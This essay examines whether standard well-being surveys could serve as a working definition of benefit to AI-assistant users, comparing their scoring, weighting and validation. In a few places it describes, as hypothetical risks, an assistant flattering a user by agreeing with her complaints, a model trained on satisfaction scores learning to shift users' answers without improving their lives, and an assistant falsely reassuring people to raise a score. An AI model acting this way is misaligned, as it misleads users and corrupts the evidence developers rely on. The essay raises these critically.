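# Well-being surveys as a working definition of benefit to AI users

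## What would it mean to define benefit to users by a well-being survey?

A well-being survey is a standard set of questions about how a person's life is going, with a rule for scoring the answers. Health researchers, psychologists and economists have built many. The World Health Organization has a quality-of-life questionnaire, WHOQOL. The Global Flourishing Study, an international research project, uses 12 questions about six parts of life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a related measure, the Better Life Index, which compares whole countries on 11 topics.

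Developers of AI assistants mostly use a narrower measure, whether a user liked an answer. Several researchers have therefore suggested that developers judge their products by how users' lives go, using an existing survey. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) states the idea plainly. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, developed the measure behind the 12 questions.

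### One month of conversations

Suppose a woman talks with an AI assistant almost every evening for a month about her failing marriage. The assistant is patient, agrees with most of her complaints and helps her word messages to her husband. Six months later, the couple has separated. Did the assistant benefit her?

Judged by her approval of the answers, she benefited, since she gave nearly all of them a thumbs-up. Developers train on roughly this kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar user, who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. It points out that no single comforting reply is wrong, but that weeks of them can put off an honest look at the situation, and that a test that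 grades one reply at a time misses this harm.

A researcher might instead ask her six months later how satisfied she is with her life as a whole. She answers 6 out of 10, up from 3, because the quarrels have stopped. That also looks like a benefit.

Suppose she now answers all 12 questions (the numbers here are invented). Her happiness score has risen from 3 to 5.5 and health from 6 to 6.5, while character has stayed at 7. Meaning has fallen from 6 to 5.5, contentment with her relationships from 4 to 2.5, and financial security from 8 to 3, because she now pays rent on one salary. The plain average falls from 5.7 to 5.0, so by that measure she is worse off.

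None of this shows what the assistant caused, since the marriage might have ended on the same day without it. But even a developer who knew the cause would have to choose which figure to count as the benefit, and could not decide this from more data about this woman.

### Definitions and theories

An operational definition fixes a concept by naming a procedure that measures it. The physicist Percy Bridgman put the idea most boldly in 1927, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives the example of Edward Tolman, a psychologist who experimented on rats and defined hunger as "time since last feeding". He needed something he could control in a laboratory, though he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. His definition can go wrong, because a rat that got half a meal an hour ago may well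 be hungrier than one that got a full meal two hours ago. We can only notice this because we mean more by "hunger" than time since last feeding.

If a developer defined benefit as the survey score, nobody could sensibly ask whether the survey measures benefit well, because it would do so by definition. The philosopher Donald Gillies raised the same objection to the extreme version of Bridgman's view. Later psychologists settled on a looser reading, in which an operational definition is a provisional tool that researchers revise when it conflicts with the rest of what they know. A survey is a reasonable working definition of benefit only on that looser reading.

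According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a theory of well-being has to explain which things make a life go well for the person living it and why those things are good for her. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three groups.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham judged an experience by how long it lasted and how intense it was. On this view, if the woman felt more relief and less misery over the six months than she would have without the assistant, she is better off, even if the assistant's picture of her husband was false. Many people find this hard to accept. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of convincing but unreal experiences. Nozick thought plugging into it would be a big mistake.

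On a desire theory, a life goes better to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists came to favour this view partly because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to compare. But it is hard to decide which desires should count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and in endless supply, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies many desires but seems no better off. More careful versions of the theory give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or count what a person would want if she had all the facts. A user's thumbs-up is evidence only of what she wanted to hear at the time, not of either of these.

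Objective-list theories name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, an accurate understanding of her own part in the quarrels could be good for the woman even if she hated hearing it. Critics find such theories elitist. Some defenders reply by putting autonomy on the list, and others count a good only when the person also wants or enjoys it. Defenders can add that even if something is good for a person, that alone doesn't justify pushing her towards it, which matters for a product that gives advice.

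Surveys do not fit neatly into these families. The six parts of life in the 12-question measure look like an objective list, but the score for each comes from the person's own report, so someone who finds their devoted friends tiresome will score low on relationships. A survey does at least yield a number, whereas the main theories are hard to apply. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, called them "pretty much unusable in practice" because they are far too abstract, in an interview in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*.

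### The vocabulary of measurement

An *instrument* is a fixed set of questions or indicators with a rule for turning them into scores. One example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements about one's life as a whole. An *item* is one question in an instrument, such as "I am content with my friendships and relationships" in the 12-item measure. A *domain* is a part of life covered by several items. In the 12-item measure, for example, that item and one other cover the domain of relationships.

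Researchers usually take survey answers to reflect a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity such as how satisfied a person really is. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) gives the example of the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in people's answers, and the scale's developers concluded that all five items measured the same thing.

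*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of people who chat with bots on Character.AI, averaged six items into one well-being score. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.88 for this score in the first wave, which is usually interpreted to mean that about an eighth of the variation was noise.

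*Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports the claim that a score measures what its makers say it does. For the Satisfaction with Life Scale, some of the evidence came from 53 elderly people in Illinois, whose scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview. Psychologists regard that as adequate, though the scores and ratings share less than a fifth of their variation. A measure can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale gives very consistent readings but can't measure height.

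Good statistics are also not enough to choose between rival instruments. Alexandrova and Haybron cite survey data in which people's overall evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely, while reports of their feelings tracked things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. They argue that both kinds of measure could pass as valid by prevailing standards.

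*Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a hotel pays its staff based on guest ratings, they soon start asking guests for five stars at checkout.

### Yardstick, specification, target

A developer could use a well-being survey in three different ways, and an argument for one may not support another.

Used as a *yardstick*, the survey measures how users' well-being changes. Someone would give the woman the 12 items at the start and again months later, then compare her change with that of similar people randomly assigned to a different assistant or to none. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind. The trial tested Flourish, an app built around a well-being chatbot named Sunnie, and used validated instruments for all its psychological outcomes. The investigators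 needed a comparison group to tell whether the app raised well-being or only protected people against a decline.

Asking people directly what AI has done for them is much weaker evidence. In the MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had a positive overall influence on their lives. Their answers are opinions about AI's effect, and the woman who gave thumbs-ups for a month would quite possibly have agreed with them.

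When a well-being survey is used as a *specification*, it lists the goods that a model should serve, and users don't fill it in. The developer writes the survey's domain headings into the model's instructions or grades sample answers against them. The assistant might then ask the woman whether she could pay the rent alone before helping her write a final letter. A survey's validation supports this use less than one might expect, because it tested people's answers about their own lives. A model could touch on every domain in every reply and still give bad advice.

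As a *target*, the score becomes the training signal: training adjusts the model so that users' scores go up. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, write this as an equation,

$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

where *R* is what the AI system maximizes, Π is a conventional aim such as profit or engagement, *F* is a flourishing score, and α and β are weights. They want β to approach 1 in the economy of abundance that may follow artificial general intelligence. They also say that their framework is not ready to operate by itself as a reward function, since nobody has calibrated its weights or tried it in the field.

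Anderson and colleagues want an opt-in mode in which users answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers only for evaluation at first and then, "where validated, as training signals". This caution is sensible because Goodhart's law applies most strongly to training. A model rewarded when a user reports more satisfaction may learn to change her answers without improving her life. The same can happen when the survey is used only for evaluation, if a company releases whichever version scores best.

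### Why borrow an instrument

A developer could write its own questionnaire, but the argument against this is mainly that outsiders need to be able to check the result. The 12-item measure is public, so a user or a regulator can read it and object to a question. Researchers have used it in many countries, while a new questionnaire would have no track record. The people who wrote the 12-item measure also do not run a chatbot company. A firm that earns more the longer people chat would be tempted to favour a measure on which long chats look healthy.

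Shared instruments should also let readers compare studies, but such comparisons are mostly not possible yet. *Living with AI Companions* took its six items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) used the Short Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale, and the MIT Media Lab used the Harvard Flourishing Index.

Even people close to the 12-item measure modify it. Ruan and colleagues object that surveys are too costly and too slow for companies that adopt AI quickly, and they add indicators from existing records, such as sickness absence and the use of support services. They concede that these figures can reflect either worse conditions or better access to help. Their six dimensions drop character as a separate heading and include the state of the planet. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* lists another six, including community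 well-being. Each change may improve the measure, but the testing of the original does not apply to the modified versions.

### VanderWeele and Teubner's proposal

VanderWeele and Teubner make a weaker claim than the equation above. They define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, and they assess it through happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They consider the first five ends in themselves and financial security a means to them. They say that nearly all cultures seem to value the items on this list, but they do not claim that it is complete.

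They suggest using these six domains as a specification for model answers. If developers trained language models to direct people towards the domains, they argue, the answers would more often be good for users, "however imperfect". They do not propose training a model to raise users' scores. For finished products, they want formal evaluations, ideally randomized trials, in which the 12-item measure may help.

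They write that "such metrics will always be imperfect," but think trying is better than a status quo that often has no meaningful guardrails. This is a good argument for trials, where a mediocre instrument wastes some money but does little other harm. It is less convincing for the specification, because a badly chosen list would shape every conversation the model has.

Borrowing a survey does not remove commercial interests either. VanderWeele reports consulting fees from Gloo, a company that scores language models on flourishing, and Harvard receives revenue under a licence agreement with Gloo.

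VanderWeele and Teubner give some of their firmest advice before any survey has tested it. They want developers to discontinue most or all chatbots that act as friends or partners, because these may ease loneliness for a while but weaken people's capacity for relationships later. They would also like assistants to send users back to other people, so the woman would have heard early on that she might talk to a friend or a counsellor. Trials with long follow-up could test part of this. But VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that companion chatbots may change the chances of friendship even for people who never use them. A trial that compares users with non-users would then understate the harm, because both groups would have been harmed.

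## What do the three instruments ask, and how are they scored?

WHOQOL and the 12-item measure are questionnaires that people fill in about their own lives, while the Better Life Index is a collection of national statistics. A developer who borrows one of them takes on its scoring rule as well as its list of topics, and the same user can count as better or worse off depending on that rule.

### WHOQOL

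When the World Health Organization began work on WHOQOL, doctors already had statistics on death and disease, and several questionnaires about how far illness interferes with daily life. *WHOQOL-BREF* (Harper, 1996), the manual for the short version, explains why WHO wanted another questionnaire. The existing ones measured the effects of disease but not quality of life itself, and most came from North America or Britain and translated poorly. WHO also thought medicine had become too mechanical, and hoped that asking patients about their quality of life would make doctors pay attention to it.

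WHO defines quality of life as a person's perception of their position in life, in the context of their culture and values and in relation to their "goals, expectations, standards and concerns". The definition is deliberately subjective, so two people with the same bad knee can correctly give different answers because one of them had hoped to run marathons. Harper also warns that quality of life in this sense can't simply be equated with life satisfaction or "well-being". A developer who used WHOQOL as its definition of benefit would be claiming more for it than its makers did.

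Researchers developed WHOQOL in 15 places at once, among them Bath, Harare, Madras, Tokyo and Zagreb, instead of writing it in one language and translating it later, as is normal for questionnaires. Each centre held focus groups with patients, healthy people and health professionals to find out which aspects of life mattered, and the groups wrote up to six questions on each aspect. The organisers pooled the questions and merged those that meant the same thing. That left 236 questions on 29 aspects of life, or *facets*, and every centre tested them on about 300 people. The organisers used the results to select the 100 questions of the WHOQOL-100, with four on each of 24 facets and four on health and quality of life in general.

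Most of the people in those first trials were ill, because the sampling rules called for 250 respondents with a disease or impairment for every 50 without. That makes sense for a tool meant for clinical trials, but most users of an AI assistant are presumably well.

A hundred questions is a lot for a study that measures quality of life as only one of several outcomes, so the WHOQOL Group also made a short form, the WHOQOL-BREF. *Development of the World Health Organization WHOQOL-BREF Quality of Life Assessment* (Harper, Power and WHOQOL Group, 1998) describes how the group chose the items. From each of the 24 facets, they took the question whose answers correlated most strongly with the total score. They then replaced six of these, including three about a person's surroundings that correlated too strongly with the psychological questions. Two general questions, one about quality of life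 and one about health, bring the total to 26.

The 24 specific questions fall into four domains:

- Physical health has seven: pain, need for medical treatment, energy, getting around, sleep, daily activities and capacity for work.
- The psychological domain has six: enjoyment of life, meaning, concentration, acceptance of one's looks, satisfaction with oneself, and how often one feels low or anxious.
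- Social relationships has only three: personal relationships, sex life and support from friends.
- Environment has eight: safety, healthy surroundings, money, access to information, leisure, housing, health services and transport.

Respondents choose one of five answers, numbered 1 to 5, thinking about the last two weeks. Three of the questions run the wrong way (a high number means more pain, more need for treatment or more low moods), so the scorer reverses them first. The domain score is the average answer multiplied by 4, which gives a scale from 4 to 20 that matches the WHOQOL-100. A further conversion stretches this to a scale from 0 to 100:

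$$T = \frac{4\bar{x} - 4}{16} \times 100$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average answer in the domain and *T* is the final score. Suppose a man answers 4 for his personal relationships, 3 for his sex life and 5 for the support he gets from friends. His average is 4, which becomes 16 on the 4 to 20 scale and 75 on the 0 to 100 scale.

The manual includes a table for scoring by hand, but its rounding is rough. If the man's three answers added up to 13 instead of 12, the table would give him a score of 81, and a total of 14 would give him 94. The formula gives about 83 and 92. The difference hardly matters to a doctor who wants to know which part of a patient's life is going worst, but a developer looking for small changes between two versions of a product should use the formula.

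An item also carries more weight when its domain has fewer items. One of the eight environment items covers how available the information is that a person needs from day to day. This is probably the WHOQOL item that a good AI assistant could improve most easily. If a user's answer rises from 2 to 4, her environment score goes up by about 6 points out of 100. The same rise in her satisfaction with her friends' support would add about 17 points to her social relationships score. The increase is nearly three times as large because that score averages three items instead of eight, not because anyone decided that friends matter more than information.

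WHOQOL has no overall score. It produces four domain scores and keeps the two general questions separate, so a developer who wanted a single figure would have to choose weights for the domains. Those weights could come from the data. Harper and colleagues checked how well the four domain scores predicted people's overall ratings of their health and quality of life. In the data from five newly added centres, physical health had a standardized weight of 0.33 and social relationships only 0.13. But the overall ratings were partly ratings of health, which favoured the physical health domain, so this difference is a poor reason to give social relationships less weight.

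Harper's manual requires researchers to keep the questions in order and the wording of the instructions unchanged, since the meaning of a question can depend on the questions around it. Researchers in a particular country may add their own questions, but must put them on a separate sheet and score them separately. An assistant that asked one WHOQOL question in each evening's conversation would therefore not be using WHOQOL by its makers' standards. The manual also requires anyone who wants to use the form to consult the WHOQOL Group first.

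WHO still distributes the 1996 manual for the short form. It also offers 2012 revisions of the longer form and of two special versions, one for people with HIV and one with 32 extra questions on spirituality, religion and personal beliefs. WHO did not make the translations it links to and takes no responsibility for them. The page provides questionnaires and scoring guides, but a developer would need to find or collect its own data for comparison.

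### The Better Life Index

The OECD launched the Better Life Index in 2011 as an interactive website. The site's earlier guide, OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?*, states the aim of involving citizens in the debate about whether wealth is all that matters in judging how a society is doing. Of the 11 topics it lists, three cover material conditions (housing, income and jobs) and eight cover quality of life (community, education, environment, governance, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance).

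Since the OECD revised the index in 2025, it has had 24 headline indicators, with one to three for each topic. Most come from official statistics, but a couple come from the Gallup World Poll, an opinion survey. The revision also changed what some topics measure. The old jobs topic combined the employment rate, personal earnings, long-term unemployment and job security. Its replacement, Work and Job Quality, combines the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long paid working hours. A country could therefore do better on work in the new edition without any change in its labour market, and the OECD warns against comparing editions. The OECD estimated about 8% of the data because some countries lack some of the figures.

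The indicators come in different units, such as dollars and years, so the OECD first converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1. The method is called min-max normalization:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

Suppose life expectancy ranges from 75 years in the worst country to 85 in the best. A country at 82 years scores (82 − 75) / (85 − 75), or 0.7. For something bad, like homicide, the OECD subtracts the result from 1. It then averages the indicators within each topic, giving each the same weight.

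Scores of this kind are relative, so a score of 1 means only that a country is the best of those compared. If life expectancy in the best country rose to 87, the score of the country at 82 would drop from 0.7 to 0.58, even though its own life expectancy had not changed.

The last step is to combine the topics, using weights that each visitor to the site chooses. The OECD publishes no ranking of its own, and in its guide it answers the question of which country is number one with "That's up to you!" Visitors rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 10, with a default of 5, and the site divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get the weights. Someone who rates Knowledge and Skills 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5 gives it a weight of 10/60, about 17%, and each of the others about 8%.

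The choice of weights can easily reverse the order. Take two invented countries and only two topics:

| | Income | Environment | Equal weights | 0.8 income, 0.2 environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Country B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A. A scores higher once income gets slightly more than 54% of the weight, and it leads by a wide margin for someone who cares mostly about income. Two reasonable people could read the same statistics correctly and disagree about which country has the better life.

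This is more transparent than a fixed formula, because a formula also has weights, even if they are all equal and unstated. An AI developer could also let users say how much each part of life matters to them.

The index itself is much less useful to a developer. It describes countries, so it can supply a list of topics but cannot measure one user. The woman with the failing marriage would have the same scores as everybody else in her country, before and after her month of conversations. The index would also change very little if an assistant did a lot of good. In a country with 20 million working-age adults, an assistant that found jobs for 10,000 unemployed people would raise the employment rate by 0.05 percentage points. According to the OECD's older guide, most of the indicators are not available for units smaller than a country, so looking at one city or social group would not usually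 help either.

### The 12 items

VanderWeele proposed the 12-item measure, also called the Secure Flourish measure or Secure Flourish Index, in 2017, before the study that now uses it. Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019) explain in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* that they took questions from existing surveys whenever possible, to benefit from earlier testing and make comparison easier. For instance, the questions on life satisfaction, happiness, health and worthwhile activities resemble those of national statistics offices.

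Few general questions about character turned up in the literature, so the two in the measure are new. Each is a single sentence meant to capture two of Plato's four cardinal virtues, one covering prudence and justice and the other fortitude and temperance.

Respondents answer each item with a whole number from 0 to 10. In paraphrase, the items are:

| Domain | Item | 0 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|
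| Happiness | Satisfaction with life overall at present | Not satisfied at all | Completely satisfied |
| Happiness | How happy one usually feels | Extremely unhappy | Extremely happy |
| Health | Physical health | Poor | Excellent |
| Health | Mental health | Poor | Excellent |
| Meaning | Whether one's activities are worthwhile | Not at all | Completely |
| Meaning | Whether one understands one's purpose | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
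| Character | Always doing good, even when it is hard | Not true of me | Completely true of me |
| Character | Always being able to put off happiness for the sake of more later | Not true of me | Completely true of me |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Relationships | Whether relationships are as satisfying as one wants | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
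| Financial security | Worry about monthly bills | Worry all the time | Never worry |
| Financial security | Worry about safety, food or housing | Worry all the time | Never worry |

The two items on financial security measure how much people worry, not how much money they have. A rich man who worries about his investments could score lower than a pensioner who gets by without worrying. An assistant could also raise this score by reassuring people who ought to be worried.

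The measure also has no fixed period like WHOQOL's two weeks. People report how they "usually" feel, or how things are "in general". Their answers should therefore depend less on one bad day, but it's also unclear how soon after a change a user's answers should shift.

Researchers score the measure by averaging all 12 answers, which weights the six domains equally because each has two items. A shorter version, the Flourish Index, leaves out financial security. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues consider the shorter version more coherent as a concept, but think the longer one may be better in practice because it gives some indication of whether a good life is likely to last. They kept both short so that researchers could fit them into surveys on other subjects.

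### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study surveys the same people every year, using these 12 questions and many others. VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, a sociologist at Baylor University in Texas, direct it, and the polling company Gallup does the fieldwork. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report on the first wave, which included 202,898 people in 22 countries (counting Hong Kong as one). The samples are roughly representative of each country's adults and range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The team chose the countries, none of which is low-income, to cover as much of the world's population as possible, to include different cultures and religions, and to make the work practical.

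Gallup did most of the first round of interviews for the Global Flourishing Study in 2023, the second in 2024 and the third in 2025. A fourth is in progress, with data due in 2027 (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, 2026). Mainland China joined in the second round, and the study now covers countries with about 64% of the world's population. Researchers who register their plans first have been able to get the third round of data since March 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Available Data*. Baylor University announced in April that anyone can download most of the data from the first two rounds without registering (*World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, 2026).

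Following the same people lets researchers see who changed, which a fresh sample each year would not. With three waves, the team can test whether people whose sense of purpose grew between the first and second waves were doing better in the third, after adjusting for how they started out. This is better evidence about causes than a single survey, but weaker than a randomized trial. Panels also lose people. *Cohort update*, a preprint on the second wave, describes dropout by country and an extra mid-year survey intended to keep participants in the study. A developer that followed its own users for a year would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because users who stop liking a product leave.

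The study's definition of flourishing includes a person's community and surroundings, but the 12 items don't cover these. The team says it left them out because cultures agree more on what is good for an individual than on what makes a good community or government. The full questionnaire has separate questions on topics such as trust and political voice, mostly one for each.

The first wave is most useful to a developer as a guide to what counts as a large difference. National averages on the 12 items run from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, though VanderWeele and colleagues caution that people in different countries may understand the questions differently. The American average is 7.11, with a standard deviation of 1.66. Across all the countries, employed people average 7.20 and unemployed people looking for work average 6.51. The woman in the earlier example fell from 5.7 to 5.0, a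 drop about the same as the gap between those two groups.

### What an average hides

Suppose one user of an assistant answers 7 to all 12 questions. Another answers 8 to six of them, 9 to four, and 0 to the two on relationships. Both users' answers add up to 84, so both score 7.0. The first has a fairly good life in every respect, while the second is thriving except that her relationships could not be worse. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its product had served them equally well.

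WHOQOL would not hide this problem, because it reports social relationships separately. But a domain score can still hide a low answer within that domain. A man who is very satisfied with his sex life and his friends (5 and 5) but very dissatisfied with his personal relationships (1) gets the same social score as someone who answers 4, 4 and 3.

The result also depends on which domains are averaged. Over the six months, the woman's score fell on the full measure but rose from 5.2 to 5.4 on the shorter Flourish Index, because it leaves out her finances. Both indices come from the same researchers, and she gave the same answers for both. If she could set her own weights, as on the OECD's website, she would get the same result as the Flourish Index by moving the slider for money to 0.

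Country rankings also change depending on whether the two financial items are included. When VanderWeele and colleagues leave them out, India has the 12th-highest average of the 22 countries and Sweden the 18th. With them included, India is 19th and Sweden 13th.

The researchers use equal weights because nobody has shown other weights to be better, which is a defensible reason. They also publish results with and without the financial items, so readers can see how much those items affect the results. A company that reported a single flourishing score for its product would need to do at least as much. It should also choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick weights that made its users appear to improve.

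| | WHOQOL-BREF | Better Life Index | Secure Flourish measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One person | One country | One person |
| Domains | 4: physical health, psychological, social relationships, environment | 11 topics, from housing and income to safety and work-life balance | 6: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial security |
| Kind of data | Self-report, 26 items about the last two weeks | Mostly official statistics, with some survey data | Self-report, 12 items with no fixed period |
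| Weights | Equal within each domain; no overall score | Equal within each topic; the reader weights the topics | Equal for all six domains |
| Intended use | Clinical trials, population health research, patient care | Public debate and comparison of countries | Surveys with room for only a few questions on flourishing |

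## What does validation show, and does it make the items goods?

Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking whether people's answers fit the pattern they would expect if it measured what its makers say it does. A developer that borrowed the 12-item measure or the WHOQOL-BREF would be relying on these checks. The checks can show that two questions about relationships belong together, or that ill people score lower than healthy ones, but showing that good relationships are good for anyone takes a different kind of argument.

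### Writing and grouping the questions

Validation begins with researchers trying out draft questions on a few people and asking what they took each one to mean. OECD (2025), for example, recommends a question about pain that leaves out words such as "physical". It asks statistical offices to publish their own test results on whether people take the question to cover mental pain too, which statistics on the answers alone would not settle.

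Translation can also change a question. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues had professional translators put the 12 items into each language and other people translate them back into English, so that the team could discuss any differences. Local advisers then checked whether garment workers would understand the translations. The workers, in Sri Lanka, Cambodia, China and Mexico, all made clothes for the same global brand, while the American participants were customers of a financial institution. The Americans were 46 on average and the Cambodians 25. These participants are more varied than the students who fill in many psychology questionnaires, but they don't represent the populations of the five countries.

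In factor analysis, researchers look for questions whose answers rise and fall together. In one half of the American sample, the two relationship items correlated at 0.81, so they clearly form a pair. Some of the other pairs are less clear. Mental health correlated at 0.65 with happiness but only at 0.49 with physical health, the other health item. The feeling that one's activities are worthwhile correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.72) than with understanding one's purpose (0.65). The happiness and meaning items ended up in the same group no matter how many groups Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues allowed.

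They then tested their own six-domain grouping on the other half of the Americans and on the other four samples. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which items belong together and calculate how closely that model reproduces the actual correlations between items. On the CFI, a common index of fit, values above 0.95 count as good and values above 0.90 as acceptable.

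| Sample | People | Fit of the six domains (CFI) | Alpha, all 12 items | Alpha, without the financial items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,083 | 0.976 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Sri Lanka | 1,284 | 0.968 | 0.806 | 0.846 |
| China | 419 | 0.933 | 0.811 | 0.879 |
| Cambodia | 587 | 0.994 | 0.816 | 0.895 |
| Mexico | 2,500 | 0.985 | 0.763 | 0.822 |

The fit is good nearly everywhere, so the six domains are a reasonable way to sort the answers. But the model puts no limit on how strongly the domains can correlate, so a good fit doesn't show that happiness and meaning are separate parts of life. Nor does it show whether the survey left out a seventh domain.

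The four domains of the WHOQOL-BREF fit the data less well. Harper and colleagues found a CFI of about 0.90 in both sets of data from the original centres and 0.87 in the data from five new ones. They raised the 0.87 to 0.901 by loosening the model in five places. For instance, they let answers on pain and on need for medical treatment correlate more strongly than the physical health domain alone would predict. That change is sensible, but a model that only just passes after being adjusted to fit the same data is weaker evidence than one that passes without adjustment.

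### Reliability

The two right-hand columns of the table give Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the items. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7 or 0.8. In every country, alpha is lower with the two financial items than without them, because worries about money correlate only weakly with the other answers. In the American data, the financial items' correlations with the two character items were between 0.05 and 0.10.

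A researcher who wanted the highest possible alpha would therefore drop the financial items, and the survey would no longer measure the biggest loss of the woman with the failing marriage. Alpha is a good guide to which items to keep when they all reflect one underlying thing. But if flourishing consists of several goods, as VanderWeele's definition suggests, those goods don't have to rise and fall together, and a modest alpha is no reason to leave one out.

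Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so to find out whether scores are stable, researchers put the same questions to the same people again later. Harper and colleagues did this after two to eight weeks with 391 people in Bath, Harare, Tilburg and Zagreb, most of them healthy students. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66 for physical health, 0.72 for the psychological domain, 0.76 for social relationships and 0.87 for environment.

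A low correlation can mean that the answers are noisy or that people's health changed in the meantime, and this test cannot separate the two. Either way, the result is a warning for developers, because scores move a fair amount over about a month even without a new chatbot. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues used a single round of answers, so their study has no such correlations for the 12 items.

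### Comparisons with the outside world

Researchers also check a questionnaire against other measures. Harper and colleagues report that domain scores on the short WHOQOL form correlate at 0.89 to 0.95 with scores on the 100-item version. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the long form contains the short form's questions.

Comparing ill and healthy people is a more demanding test. In the five new centres, healthy people scored higher in all four domains. The reported statistics imply a large gap for physical health, about one standard deviation, but a gap only about an eighth that size for environment. This is roughly what one would hope for, because illness should affect people's bodies more than their housing or transport.

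*The World Health Organization's WHOQOL-BREF quality of life assessment* (2004) describes a larger field trial with 11,830 sick and well adults in 23 countries. Alpha was about 0.8 for three of the domains and 0.68 for social relationships, which has only three items. The trial confirmed that the questionnaire distinguishes sick people from well ones. The paper calls the questionnaire's reliability good to excellent but the tests of its validity "preliminary".

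None of this establishes responsiveness, a questionnaire's ability to detect a real change in one person. A questionnaire might separate the sick from the well and still miss a slow improvement. To test responsiveness, researchers need to survey people before and after a known change in their lives, such as a successful hip replacement. Those patients' scores should rise, while the scores of similar people still waiting for the operation should stay about the same. The 23-country trial surveyed each person only once, so it could not test this.

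The known change is also harder to identify for a chatbot. Surgeons can use an X-ray to tell whether a hip operation worked, but there is no comparable test for whether a month of conversation improved someone's life.

### The OECD's guidelines

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) tells national statistical offices how to ask people about their own well-being. Interviewers should use the exact wording of the questions and, for most of them, a scale from 0 to 10 with labels only at the ends. They should ask these questions near the start of a survey and never straight after a topic that may stir strong feelings. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents, and preferably 5,000. It also rules out letting one member of a household answer for another.

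A chatbot company could easily break several of these rules. If the assistant talked with the woman about her husband for an evening and then asked how satisfied she was with her life, her answer would partly reflect the conversation. People give higher ratings over the phone than face to face, so a switch from text to voice might raise scores even if no one's life had changed. A language model's estimate of the woman's well-being from her messages would be a proxy answer.

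The OECD's core set now has three questions, on life satisfaction, on whether one's activities are worthwhile, and on pain. Earlier guidelines also included questions on how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD still considers those questions valid, but moved them to an optional set because they need large samples. The move is therefore not evidence that worry matters less than pain.

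In the guidelines, the OECD also responds to the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who challenged comparisons of average answers. They argue, roughly, that ratings only put people in order. The step from 6 to 7 may be larger or smaller than the step from 7 to 8, and stretching some steps can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. The OECD cites published rebuttals and evidence that the answers predict outcomes such as later health and success at work. This is good evidence that the answers carry information, but it doesn't show that they capture everything good in a life. The OECD doesn't claim that they do, and treats subjective well-being as one part of well-being, alongside others such as income, health and safety.

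### Valid for a purpose

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, argues that an instrument is valid only for some purpose. The main example is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has 17 questions, including some about sleep. A researcher could reasonably use it to compare how common depression is in two regions. But if a company tests a pill that helps people sleep and does nothing for depression, patients who take it will score better, and the pill may be mistaken for an antidepressant.

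A chatbot could do the same to the environment domain of the WHOQOL-BREF by improving access to information while users' housing, safety and transport did not change.

Validity also depends on the population. Larroulet Philippi compares this to a mercury thermometer, which stops working at temperatures where mercury freezes, and notes that researchers don't assume a scale validated in France will work in Chile. The same caution applies to people who talk with a companion chatbot every day. When they read "I am content with my friendships and relationships", some may count the chatbot, which garment workers in 2017 presumably did not do. A few dozen cheap pilot interviews would show how common this is.

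Judging one person also demands far more of an instrument than comparing groups, because errors in individual answers mostly cancel out in an average. The typical error in one person's score is the standard error of measurement:

$$\text{SEM} = SD \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

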